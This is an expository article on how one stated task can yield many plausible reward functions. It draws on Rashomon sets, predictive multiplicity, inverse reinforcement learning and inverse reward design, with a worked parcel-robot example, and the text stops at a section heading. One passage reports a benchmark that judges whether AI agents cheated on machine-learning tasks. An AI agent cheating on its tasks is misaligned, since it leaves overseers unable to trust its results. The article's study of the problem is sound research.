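# Multiple plausible reward functions for a single stated task

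## Reward functions, stated tasks and the Rashomon set

A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes. An agent is any program that acts in an environment, such as the software that steers a delivery robot. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent learns by trial and error to make the total of these numbers as large as it can. But people mostly state tasks in words, which somebody has to turn into numbers, and the words rarely determine which numbers to use. For example, "Deliver the parcels quickly and without damage" doesn't specify how much speed to give up for a lower risk of damage.

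So one task statement (a person's description of what an agent should do) can lead to many reward functions, each based on a defensible reading of the statement. Agents trained on different reward functions may or may not behave alike. Statisticians encountered a similar problem decades ago, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. They call the set of such models a Rashomon set, and they have developed ways to measure how much the models in it disagree. Much of that work applies to reward functions, but some of it does not.

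### How an agent learns from rewards

The usual mathematical model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it with five parts, $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of the environment's possible states, and $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take. $P$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. $R$ is the reward function, which assigns a single number to each combination of state, action and next state. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

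For a delivery robot, a state might record where the robot is, which parcels are still aboard and what condition they are in. The actions include turning, speeding up and unloading. $P$ includes the chance that a parcel falls when the robot takes a corner fast. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that "Markov" means each state must contain whatever matters from the past, so that the agent can decide from the present state alone.

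A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, formally a mapping from states to actions. Run a policy in the environment and the result is a trajectory, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as the full sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return is the total reward over that sequence, with later rewards discounted where the setting calls for it:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

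Discounting matters most for tasks that never end, because an agent that kept receiving the same reward would otherwise accumulate an infinite return. A delivery run ends, so $\gamma$ can be 1 and the return is a plain sum of the rewards. The same policy may earn different returns on different runs because of chance, so the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, the average over all the ways a run could go.

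That is the whole objective. Once somebody has written $R$, the task statement has no further influence on what the agent learns.

Now take the parcels. Suppose the designer settles on 10 points per parcel delivered, minus 1 per minute, minus $k$ per damaged parcel:

$$G_k = 10 \times \text{parcels} - \text{minutes} - k \times \text{damaged parcels}$$

The task statement doesn't determine the damage penalty $k$. With $k = 5$, damage cancels half the reward for a delivery. With $k = 10$, delivering a damaged parcel earns nothing, and with $k = 20$, the robot would have done better to leave that parcel at the depot. A bookshop and a pharmacy might well choose different values of $k$, even though both would accept the same task statement.

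The robot trains in a building that allows only two plans, where a plan is the whole course of a run under some policy. Plan A delivers 10 parcels in 20 minutes and plan B delivers the same 10 in 30 minutes, both with no damage. Because nothing breaks, the last term is always zero, so A earns 80 points and B earns 70 for any value of $k$. All three reward functions therefore lead to plan A, and no amount of testing in this building would show a difference between the three robots.

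### Many models, one data set

In the essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) named the statistical version of this the "Rashomon effect": one class of functions contains many different equations with about the same minimum error rate. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people witness the same incident and then testify in court, reporting the same facts but giving very different accounts of what happened.

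Linear regression is the easiest case. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from a set of 30, and many of the resulting equations will usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman printed three such equations that use largely different variables. An analyst who wants to know which variables matter has three incompatible answers and no basis in the data for preferring any of them. Breiman found a similar result with neural networks. He ran a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data.

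Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that, as a result, a statistician who hopes to recover the model that generated the data cannot determine which one it was. The designer in the training building likewise cannot determine what the person meant.

To make the idea exact, pick a class of models $\mathcal{H}$, a data set $D$, a loss $L$ that measures error, a reference model $h_0$ (normally the best in the class) and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set is then

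$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon(h_0) = \{ h \in \mathcal{H} : L(h; D) \le L(h_0; D) + \epsilon \}$$

or in words, every model in the class whose error is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the reference model's. Every ingredient here is somebody's choice. A wider class lets in more models, and so does a larger tolerance. How large should the tolerance be? Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give a practical answer: large enough that the set probably contains the model that would do best in actual use, which an analyst can judge from confidence intervals for performance on new data. Throwing out a model because it did slightly worse on the training data is hard to defend when that same model may do better later.

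For some simple classes of model, a computer can list the whole Rashomon set. This is generally infeasible for neural networks, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses an "empirical Rashomon set", the near-best members of a pool of networks that the researchers trained. This set includes only networks that their particular training procedures happened to produce.

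### Predictive multiplicity

Breiman worried about explanations. Marx and colleagues turned to the predictions themselves. Do equally good models give different answers about the same person? When they do, the problem has predictive multiplicity, and Marx and colleagues offer two measures of how much. Take a baseline classifier $h_0$ and cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$. For each competing model $h$ in the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}$, let $d_i(h)$ be 1 if $h$ and $h_0$ give case $x_i$ different predictions, and 0 if the predictions match. Ambiguity is then

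$$\alpha_\epsilon = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}} d_i(h)$$

and discrepancy is

$$\delta_\epsilon = \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_i d_i(h)$$

Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model reverses the baseline's prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the analyst replaced the baseline with a single competing model. The formulas differ only in that ambiguity takes the maximum over competing models separately for each case, while discrepancy takes it once across all cases. Discrepancy can never be larger than ambiguity, because all the reversals it counts must come from the same model.

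A toy problem from Marx and colleagues shows how far apart discrepancy and ambiguity can be. It has 100 cases with two yes/no features, 25 cases for each of the four combinations, and the true label is positive if exactly one feature is present. The best linear classifiers get three of the four combinations right, and there are four such classifiers, each with 25 errors. Any two of them give different predictions on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. On every case, one of the four disagrees with the other three, so ambiguity is 100%. The four classifiers tie exactly, so these figures hold at a tolerance of zero.

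When two models give different yes/no predictions for the same case, one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. This gives $\delta_\epsilon \le 2\hat{R}(h_0) + \epsilon$, where $\hat{R}(h_0)$ is the baseline's error rate. Very accurate models can therefore disagree on only a small share of cases.

Models that predict reoffending are not very accurate. Marx and colleagues analysed eight data sets from studies of recidivism in the United States, one of them from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, an algorithm that scores the risk that a person will reoffend. On that data set of 5,380 cases, the best linear classifier was wrong about rearrest for 32.7% of training cases and 33.4% of test cases. Marx and colleagues used integer programming, an exact search method, to cover all linear classifiers rather than a sample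 of them. To measure ambiguity, they found the most accurate classifier that reversed the prediction for each case, then checked whether its error was still within the tolerance.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, discrepancy on the COMPAS data was 17% and ambiguity was 44%, meaning that for nearly half of the people, at least one model of almost the same accuracy would have given the opposite prediction. The share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight data sets, so the effect is often large, but not always. On the violent-crime version of the COMPAS data, the share was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

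Marx and colleagues then tried a quicker method. They fitted 1,100 logistic regression models to the COMPAS data with different penalty settings, kept the good ones and counted conflicts. This gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. The pool missed over three quarters of the ambiguity because all 1,100 models came from varying the same two settings. Sampling can therefore prove that conflict exists, but a sample with no conflict proves very little, and this limitation also applies to sampling reward functions.

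*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports less disagreement between models in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009, than with COMPAS. Singh and Castillo built 78 similarly accurate scoring models from records of about 17,500 releases. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70% of people, although their coefficients varied a great deal. Most disagreements involved people close to the cut-off.

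Singh and Castillo suggest that their entry conditions may partly explain the mild disagreement. To enter the pool, a model had to be accurate, its scores had to move in the sensible direction with every feature, and its error rates had to be similar across groups. If the same holds for reward functions, a stricter test of plausibility should also reduce disagreement among those that pass. However, some of the mildness comes from the choice of measure. About 30% of people still had at least one dissenting model, not so far below 44%, and the 78 models, which came from a time-limited search, are again only a sample.

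Counting reversals can also overstate disagreement. Hsu and Calmon (2022) point out in *Rashomon Capacity* that two models may nearly agree, estimating the same probability at 0.49 and 0.51, yet make opposite predictions when the cut-off is one half.

### From models to reward functions

When the Rashomon set idea is applied to reward functions, a candidate reward function replaces a model, fit to the stated intent replaces accuracy, and the behaviour of the agent trained on the candidate replaces predictions. The Rashomon set becomes the plausible set, which contains the reward functions that pass a stated test of fitting the task statement and any other evidence of intent. Predictive multiplicity becomes behavioural multiplicity, which means that agents trained on different members of the plausible set behave differently.

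This is less of a stretch than it may look. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers on the subject and proposed a definition with room for it. Two models $h_1$ and $h_2$ exhibit multiplicity if they are close on every performance measure in a chosen list and far apart on some other measure:

$$\delta^P_i(h_1, h_2) \le \epsilon^P_i \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad \delta^M(h_1, h_2) > \epsilon^M$$

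Each $\delta$ is a difference between the two models on one measure, and each $\epsilon$ is a threshold. The other measure can be anything with real-world consequences, including how models perform in conditions unlike those in training. The parcel example needs this freedom because Marx and colleagues looked for conflicts on the training data itself, and the three robots have no conflicts in the training building.

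So move them to a new building. Three plans are possible there, and each delivers all 10 parcels.

| Plan | Minutes | Damaged parcels | Return, k = 5 | Return, k = 10 | Return, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 | **60** |
| Q | 28 | 1 | 67 | **62** | 52 |
| S | 15 | 3 | **70** | 55 | 25 |

The three reward functions were indistinguishable in training, but here each has a different best plan. With $k = 5$ the best plan is S, the fast and careless one. With $k = 10$ it is Q, and with $k = 20$ it is P, which takes 40 minutes and breaks nothing.

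P always earns 60, Q earns $72 - k$ and S earns $85 - 3k$, so S is best when $k$ is below 6.5, Q when it is between 6.5 and 12, and P when it is above 12. The values 5, 10 and 20 happen to fall in three different ranges. Had the designer considered 8, 10 and 11 instead, all three robots would have followed plan Q, and the designer might have concluded that $k$ hardly matters, which is the same trap as with the 1,100 regressions.

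Hsu and Calmon's warning needs some adjusting here. At $k = 6.4$, S earns 65.8 and Q earns 65.6, but S leaves three broken parcels and Q leaves one, so nearly equal returns do not indicate similar behaviour. Measuring the difference in behaviour is a separate problem.

The closest precedent in the statistical literature is *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023), which examines the choice of what to predict. It considers a hospital that wants to pick its highest-risk patients for extra care. The hospital could rank patients by predicted health costs, predicted avoidable costs, the predicted number of active chronic illnesses, or a weighted average of the three. The weights play the same role as $k$ in the parcel example. On a partly synthetic hospital data set, changing the weights produced an ambiguity of nearly 5%. Keeping one target fixed and varying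 only the model within its tolerance produced between about 1% and slightly over 2%, depending on the target. This is one data set with three targets and linear models, so the ratio may not hold in other settings. But it shows that the choice of target can matter more than the choice among near-equal models for one target, an effect that a statistician who studies only the usual Rashomon set would miss.

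The phrase "Rashomon set" already has another meaning for agents. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) use it for policies that take the same action in every relevant state and differ only internally, for instance in which input features they weight most heavily. They trained networks from different random starts to imitate one expert, then used formal verification to identify those that behaved identically. Behavioural multiplicity is the opposite case, in which the agents act differently.

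### No test set for intent

An analyst can check a model's accuracy. Breiman describes feeding a case to the model and comparing its output with the observed outcome, with some cases held back as a test set when there is enough data. There is no equivalent check for intent, because nobody has a set of situations labelled with the correct rewards against which to score candidate reward functions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes this difficulty in its formal model. The agent doesn't know the designer's true reward function, which is too complex to codify exactly, so it optimises a proxy. An analyst cannot compute how far a candidate is from a true function that no one can write down.

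Ordinary prediction has a similar problem, since the right answers are usually unavailable when a model is used. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) start from this situation in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, but they can assume that a human expert will correctly label a difficult case when the system passes it on. The person who wants parcels delivered can also answer questions, though they may never have thought about how bad a broken parcel would be until somebody asked.

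Banerjee and colleagues also warn that models can all give the same answer and all be wrong. The same is true of reward functions. Suppose plan A takes the robot past a room full of sleeping patients. None of the three reward functions has a term for noise, so all three robots go that way, but their agreement is not evidence that anyone wanted the robot to take that route.

The tolerance is also hard to define. A Rashomon set needs a reference model and an error scale on which "within 1%" means something. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the notion does not extend naturally even to several prediction targets, because there is no baseline model to measure from, so they used a range of permitted weights instead. Reward functions have the same problem. Their returns cannot show which of them are plausible, because each reward function sets its own scale. The best plan earns 70 points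 with $k = 5$ and 60 points with $k = 20$, but the higher figure does not make $k = 5$ the better rendering of the task. The criterion for including a reward function in the plausible set therefore has to come from outside the reward function.

Finally, a classifier produces its predictions directly, whereas a reward function affects behaviour only through training, which can give different results each time. Breiman's network reached 32 different solutions from one data set. Gross and colleagues add that a single policy may succeed on one run and fail on the next when the environment involves chance. If two robots behave differently in the new building, the cause could be $k$, the random start of training or chance during the run. Before attributing the difference to $k$, an experimenter has to train several robots on the same reward function and see how much they differ from one another.

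## Deciding which reward functions are equally plausible

A reward function's returns cannot show whether it belongs in the plausible set, so an admission test needs other evidence. This can be a judge's reading of the task statement, a measure of success, demonstrations of the task, comparisons between runs, or a designer's existing reward function. Each test admits some reward functions that nobody wants or excludes some that the person who stated the task may have meant.

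### Reading the words and measuring success

The easiest test is to have a judge, human or language model, compare each candidate with the task statement and reject those that don't fit. The judge can reject a reward function that gives a parcel robot points for damage, or one that doesn't penalize delay. But "quickly and without damage" fits $k = 5$ as well as $k = 20$, so a judge who rejected one of them would be adding a preference the person never stated.

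Systems in which language models write reward functions often check something much easier than plausibility. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), unit tests confirm that the code runs and returns output of the right shape and type. *WATERFALL* (2026) checks the format, then uses a language model to judge whether the code complies with a code contract, for instance whether it ends a run only through the approved function. A reward function could pass all of these checks and still reward a robot for breaking things.

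Judging intent is harder. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) reports that developers use language-model judges for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules, and that judges that only read a finished record often struggle with borderline cases. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports on a related problem, judging whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. Two language models agreed on 93.6% of runs. Human annotators then labelled a sample chosen mostly for its difficulty, and each model matched them on only 19 of 25 cases. Even where the two models agreed, they matched the human label on only 18 of 23. The models agreed least on a task where they applied different thresholds for noise. Borderline cases matter most when building a set of plausible reward functions, because a clearly wrong candidate, such as a reward for broken parcels, can be rejected without a judge. Two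 judges with different thresholds would build different sets from the same candidates.

Researchers can use a success metric, rather than opinion, to decide which candidate reward functions to admit. They train an agent on each candidate, measure all the agents on the same scale, and admit the candidates whose agents do well enough. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compares reward functions written by language models by the performance of the agents trained on them.

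Somebody has to define success, though, and the definition may settle the question that the task statement left open. In the new building from the parcel example, all three values of $k$ succeed if success means delivering all 10 parcels. If it means delivering all 10 within half an hour, $k = 20$ fails because its robot takes 40 minutes, although the person never mentioned half an hour. A good reading can also fail the metric because one training run went badly.

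Screening candidates against a list of behaviors that nobody wants is less risky. For *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote reward functions for simplified driving tasks. There was no true reward function to compare theirs with, so the researchers counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. They used the counts to evaluate the designs, but the same list would also work for deciding which reward functions count as plausible. It would exclude plainly bad candidates without settling the trade-off between speed and care.

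### Demonstrations and the feasible reward set

People can often show what they want more easily than they can say it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. Write $J^{\pi}(r)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$, and $J^*(r)$ for the highest expected return that any policy can earn under $r$. If the demonstrator, or "expert", follows policy $\pi^E$, the feasible reward set is

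$$\mathcal{F} = \{\, r : J^{\pi^E}(r) = J^*(r) \,\}$$

which is every reward function that makes the expert's behaviour the best possible. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, describe its members as equally plausible candidates for the expert's true reward function. The phrase has an exact meaning here, namely that the demonstrations give no reason to prefer one member to another. Collecting more demonstrations of the same policy in the same environment doesn't change this.

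The set always includes the all-zero reward function, because every policy earns zero reward under it, so $J^{\pi^E}(0) = 0 = J^*(0)$ whatever the expert did. This reward function gives an agent no reason to do one thing rather than another. In the training building, an expert who follows plan A leaves $k = 5$, $10$ and $20$ in the set, along with the all-zero reward function.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that when every candidate has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the zero reward can be the only one left. An example from the 2025 paper shows how. The expert faces one of 100 equally likely situations and picks one of two actions. Each candidate gives the first action some number $\theta$, the same in every situation, and the second action zero. Suppose the expert picks the first action in 99 situations and the second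 in the remaining one. A positive $\theta$ makes that one choice a mistake, and a negative $\theta$ makes the other 99 mistakes. Only $\theta = 0$ makes none of the choices a mistake, so the single exception rules out every useful candidate.

Reward compatibility replaces the yes-or-no test with a graded one. Lazzati and colleagues measure how far the expert falls short of the best return under the candidate:

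$$\overline{C}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi^E}(r)$$

They call the shortfall $\overline{C}(r)$ "(non)compatibility" because a larger number means a worse fit. A candidate is kept if $\overline{C}(r) \le \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a chosen threshold, and setting $\Delta = 0$ gives back the feasible set. In the example with 100 situations, $\theta = 1$ has a shortfall of 0.01 and $\theta = -1$ has a shortfall of 0.99, so almost any sensible threshold keeps the correct candidate, $\theta = 1$, and excludes $\theta = -1$.

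Candidates with the same shortfall can still lead to different behaviour. In another example from Lazzati and colleagues, an expert who could have cake, soup or a muffin eats the muffin. One candidate gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0, while another swaps the values of cake and soup. Both have a shortfall of 0.01, but an agent trained on the first eats cake and an agent trained on the second eats soup. The demonstration gives no basis for choosing between the two candidates because it doesn't show whether the expert prefers cake or soup.

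To test a candidate reward function, an analyst averages the return of the demonstrated runs under it, estimates the best achievable return by exploring the environment, and subtracts the first from the second to get the shortfall. The analyst can test one candidate at a time, without computing the whole infinite set, but exploring may be unsafe with a real vehicle. Lazzati and colleagues construct a case in which the same candidate has a shortfall of either 0 or 1, depending on what an untried action would do, and even infinitely many recorded runs could not determine which. With recorded data alone, the analyst can report only the best and worst values the shortfall might take.

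### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The feasible set assumes a perfect expert, but few people deliver parcels perfectly. Lazzati and colleagues also consider an expert whose shortfall under the true reward function lies in a known range $[L, U]$, and accept the candidates that give a shortfall in that range. If $L$ is above zero, this rules out the all-zero function, which always gives a shortfall of zero, and any other candidate that gives the expert a shortfall below $L$. But it's hard to see how an analyst would know $L$ in practice.

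An upper limit is easier to supply, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, show how much several upper limits can achieve together. Each demonstrator $i$ comes with a declared bound $\epsilon_i$ on their shortfall. The bound defines a set of admissible reward functions for that demonstrator, and the method keeps only those that every demonstrator's set contains:

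$$\mathcal{R} = \bigcap_i \{\, r : J^*(r) - J^{\pi_i}(r) \le \epsilon_i \,\}$$

Suppose two people drive the robot through the new building, and each declares that their plan falls short by at most 5 points. The first driver follows plan Q, which falls short by 3 points under $k = 5$, 0 under $k = 10$ and 8 under $k = 20$, so only $k = 5$ and $k = 10$ fit the declared bound. The second driver follows plan P, which falls short by 10, 2 and 0 points under the same three values, so only $k = 10$ and $k = 20$ fit. Only $k = 10$ is consistent with both drives.

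Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of plausible reward functions. The set always shrinks if the new demonstrator has a small enough bound on suboptimality and spends enough time on states and actions that no earlier demonstrator visited. Kim and colleagues also prove that no demonstrator has to be close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators together rule out every seriously wrong candidate.

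They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. From the admissible set they picked the reward function that most favoured the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, then measured how far the truly best policy fell short under it. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that fits one reward function to all the demonstrations pooled, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to reward frequent behaviour, which here was ignoring the portals.

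A second experiment used a small language model and five demonstrators who each knew one arithmetic tool. The fitted model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. Indifference between the two answers would give 50%.

Both experiments assess one chosen reward function, so they don't show that every function in the set is sensible. Kim and colleagues exclude the all-zero function by requiring rewards that are never negative and sum to one. A function that gives the same reward everywhere still passes, and it is just as useless for training. The declared bounds matter even more. If the person's real $k$ was 5, the driver on plan P was 10 points short of the best plan, so the declared bound of 5 was wrong and the intersection excludes the true reward function. Where the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues tune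 them, starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

### Comparing pairs of runs

A person who cannot drive the robot can still watch two runs and say which was better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function reproduces such choices. As *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) sets it out, the analyst takes every pair that the person has compared, ranks the same pair by expected return under the candidate, and computes

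$$\sigma = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{\sqrt{(N_+ + N_- + T_r)(N_+ + N_- + T_h)}}$$

$N_+$ is the number of pairs that the person and the candidate reward function rank the same way, and $N_-$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $T_r$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $T_h$ is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement and $-1$ means complete disagreement.

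Suppose the person prefers plan Q to plan P and plan P to plan S, which gives three pairs to compare. With $k = 10$, the robot ranks the plans in the same order and scores 1. With $k = 20$, it ranks P above Q, so it gets two pairs right and one wrong and scores 0.33. With $k = 5$, it gets only one pair right and scores $-0.33$.

Comparisons can rule out reward functions that a demonstration leaves plausible. A demonstration of plan Q is consistent with any $k$ from 6.5 to 12, but these three comparisons narrow $k$ to between about 8.3 and 12 because they also show how the person ranks the two rejected plans. They also rule out the all-zero function, which ties every pair, so the numerator is zero and it shows no agreement.

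The coefficient uses only the order of the runs, not the size of the differences. A candidate that penalizes a broken vase slightly more than a delay scores the same as one that penalizes it a hundred times more, as long as both order every compared pair the same way. The pairs also have to contain the relevant trade-off. In the training building the only pair is A and B, and every value of $k$ scores 1.

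### The written reward function as evidence

Often the only evidence besides the wording of the task is a reward function that somebody has already written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats that function as evidence of what the designer wants instead of a definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice designs a robot expecting grass and dirt paths and forgets that there might be lava. Her training map had no lava, so her function doesn't reflect a deliberate judgement about it.

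The method needs a model of how designers choose. It assumes that a designer is likely to write a given function to the extent that an agent optimising it in the training environment earns a high return by the designer's true standard. Let $\tilde r$ be the written function, $r^*$ the true one, $\tilde M$ the training environment and $\tilde\pi$ the policy that results from optimising $\tilde r$ there. Then the likelihood is

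$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, J^{\tilde\pi}(r^*)\big)}{Z(r^*)}$$

where $\beta$ describes how good the designer is at the job. At $\beta = 0$ the designer writes functions at random, and a large $\beta$ means that they nearly always write one of the best. $Z(r^*)$ adds up the numerator over every function that the designer could have written, so that the probabilities sum to one. Without it, a true reward function that paid generously for everything would look probable for no good reason. Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood around:

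$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, J^{\tilde\pi}(r^*)\big)}{Z(r^*)}\, P(r^*)$$

This is the posterior, the probability of each possible true function after seeing the written one. $P(r^*)$ is the prior, the probability before seeing it. The task statement enters the calculation only through the prior, so the prior has to reflect whatever the statement implies.

In the training building, plan A takes 20 minutes, plan B takes 30, and nothing breaks. The designer has written the function with $k = 10$. Suppose there were six functions the designer could have written, in which $k$ is 5, 10 or 20 and each minute either subtracts or adds a point. The true function is also one of these six, all equally probable beforehand. We assume that $\beta = 0.1$ and that the robot plans perfectly.

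The written function leads to plan A. Whatever $k$ is, plan A beats plan B by 10 points if the true function penalises minutes and loses by 10 if it rewards them. The posterior is 24.4% for each of the three functions that penalise minutes and 9.0% for each of the three that reward them. The written function is therefore evidence that the person wants speed, but it gives no evidence about $k$, even though the designer typed the number 10. Raising $\beta$ to 1 nearly eliminates the functions that reward minutes and leaves $k$ values of 5, 10 and 20 with about a third each.

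The tie is exact because no plan in that building damages anything. If the designer had written $k = 10$ for the building with plans P, Q and S, that choice would have been evidence about the true reward function. Among the three functions that penalise minutes, the probabilities at $\beta = 0.1$ are 32% for $k = 5$, 40% for $k = 10$ and 28% for $k = 20$. At $\beta = 1$ they are 5%, 95% and less than 0.1%. More varied training environments therefore help to tell reward functions apart, and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses this by having designers write a separate reward function for each environment and then inferring a distribution over the true one.

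Computing $Z$ takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it with a sample of functions, or by running inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given $\beta$ demonstrations of the robot's training behaviour. The second approximation shows how similar this test is to the one based on demonstrations. Both use behaviour in a particular environment as evidence, so neither determines the reward for anything that never comes up there. In the designer model, errors are unsystematic, so it doesn't fit a designer who always forgets the same thing, and the experiments use only reward functions that are weighted sums of features. The posterior can also guide an agent's plans, but that is separate from deciding which reward functions are plausible.

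### How much tolerance to allow

Except for exact tests such as the feasible set, each of these tests needs a cut-off, which may be a threshold $\Delta$, a minimum score or a minimum probability. Measured multiplicity depends heavily on this cut-off. *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) reports a maintenance data set for which the Rashomon set holds one model at a tolerance of 0.01 and 11,328 at 0.10. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives the size of the set as $B^N$, where $N$ is the number of cases to classify and $B$ rises from 1 to 2 as the tolerance increases. For 100 cases, raising $B$ from 1.1 to 1.2 expands the set from about 14,000 models to about 83 million.

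Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least one model dissents, can only rise as models are added to the set. An ambiguity figure is therefore close to meaningless without its tolerance, which is how much less accurate than the best model a model can be and still be included. They used a tolerance of 0.1. The best model in their employment experiment was right about 78% of the time, so a model that was right 68% of the time counted as comparably good. Marx and colleagues used a tolerance of one percentage point for their reoffending figures.

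For reward functions there is the further problem of units. Suppose an expert demonstrates plan Q in the new building:

| | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of plan Q, in points | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Gap between the best and worst plans, in points | 10 | 7 | 35 |
| Shortfall as a share of that gap | 30% | 0% | 23% |

With a tolerance of 2 points, only $k = 10$ qualifies, so there is no disagreement. At 5 points, $k = 5$ also qualifies. At 10 points, all three qualify, and the three robots follow three different plans. If the shortfall is measured as a share of the gap instead, a tolerance of 25% admits $k = 20$ and rejects $k = 5$, the reverse of the result at 5 points.

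Points alone are a poor unit for measuring the shortfall. Dividing every reward by 10 leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged but cuts the shortfall to a tenth. So for any tolerance above zero, every reward function passes if it is scaled down enough, including one that would have the robot smash the parcels. Lazzati and colleagues limit rewards to between $-1$ and $1$, which prevents scaling up without limit but not scaling down. Measuring the shortfall as a share of the gap between the best and worst plans removes the problem, but it requires finding the worst plan as well as the best.

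*Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing a tolerance. Too small a value excludes genuinely different models that might suit the purpose better, while too large a value admits noise. In its experiments, any tolerance from 0.02 to 0.15 gave results within 5% of the best, so the exact choice mattered little there. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) sets the tolerance by checking accuracy on data held back from training, which gives 0.016 in its example, and recommends erring slightly on the large side.

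An analyst has no test set that records the person's intent directly, but can hold back some of the person's comparisons or demonstrations and choose the tolerance at which the admitted reward functions best predict them. If the analyst can estimate a shortfall only to within a margin $e$, a cut-off of $\Delta + e$ keeps every candidate whose true shortfall is at most $\Delta$, and a cut-off of $\Delta - e$ admits only such candidates. The larger cut-off is better for finding out whether the intent is unsettled, because wrongly admitting a candidate may lead to asking the person an unnecessary question, while wrongly rejecting one may rule out what the person meant.

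### Is "equally plausible" only the analyst's judgement?

A sceptic could say that these formulas hide the analyst's judgement. The analyst picks the test, the units, the tolerance, the prior and $\beta$. With enough freedom in these choices, they can make any task look ambiguous or clear, as the table shows with three candidates and one demonstration.

Much of this is true, and it is a good reason to fix the test before training any agents and to report results over a range of tolerances. If two robots behave differently even at the strictest tolerance that leaves more than one candidate reward function, the finding doesn't depend on a loose tolerance. If they differ only when the tolerance is very loose, readers can see that and discount the finding.

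But the best reply is that a designer who refuses to build a plausible set still makes this judgement. Setting $k = 10$ and starting training applies an admission test that accepts one candidate and rejects every other without a stated reason. In the training building, no evidence supports that choice, because the demonstrations, the comparisons and the written function all fail to separate $k = 5$ from $k = 20$. Any analyst who accepts the setup will get the same result by arithmetic.

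Given this reply, "equally plausible" can mean that the stated evidence doesn't favor any candidate reward function over the others, or that they all met the same standard. It doesn't mean that they are equally probable, because that would require a prior, and a pharmacy and a bookshop would reasonably start from different priors.

The choice of candidates is harder to defend. Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that multiplicity always depends on the class of models considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect their method to work well only if the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward function. If none of the candidates has a term for noise, widening the tolerance won't add one that does.

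## Generating the candidate reward functions

An admission test can only accept reward functions that somebody has written. If every candidate has a small penalty for damage, the plausible set will contain nothing stricter, even if the person who stated the task cares a great deal about it. Language models now make candidates easy to write, so the hard part is getting ones that differ in ways that matter.

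### From a task statement to reward code

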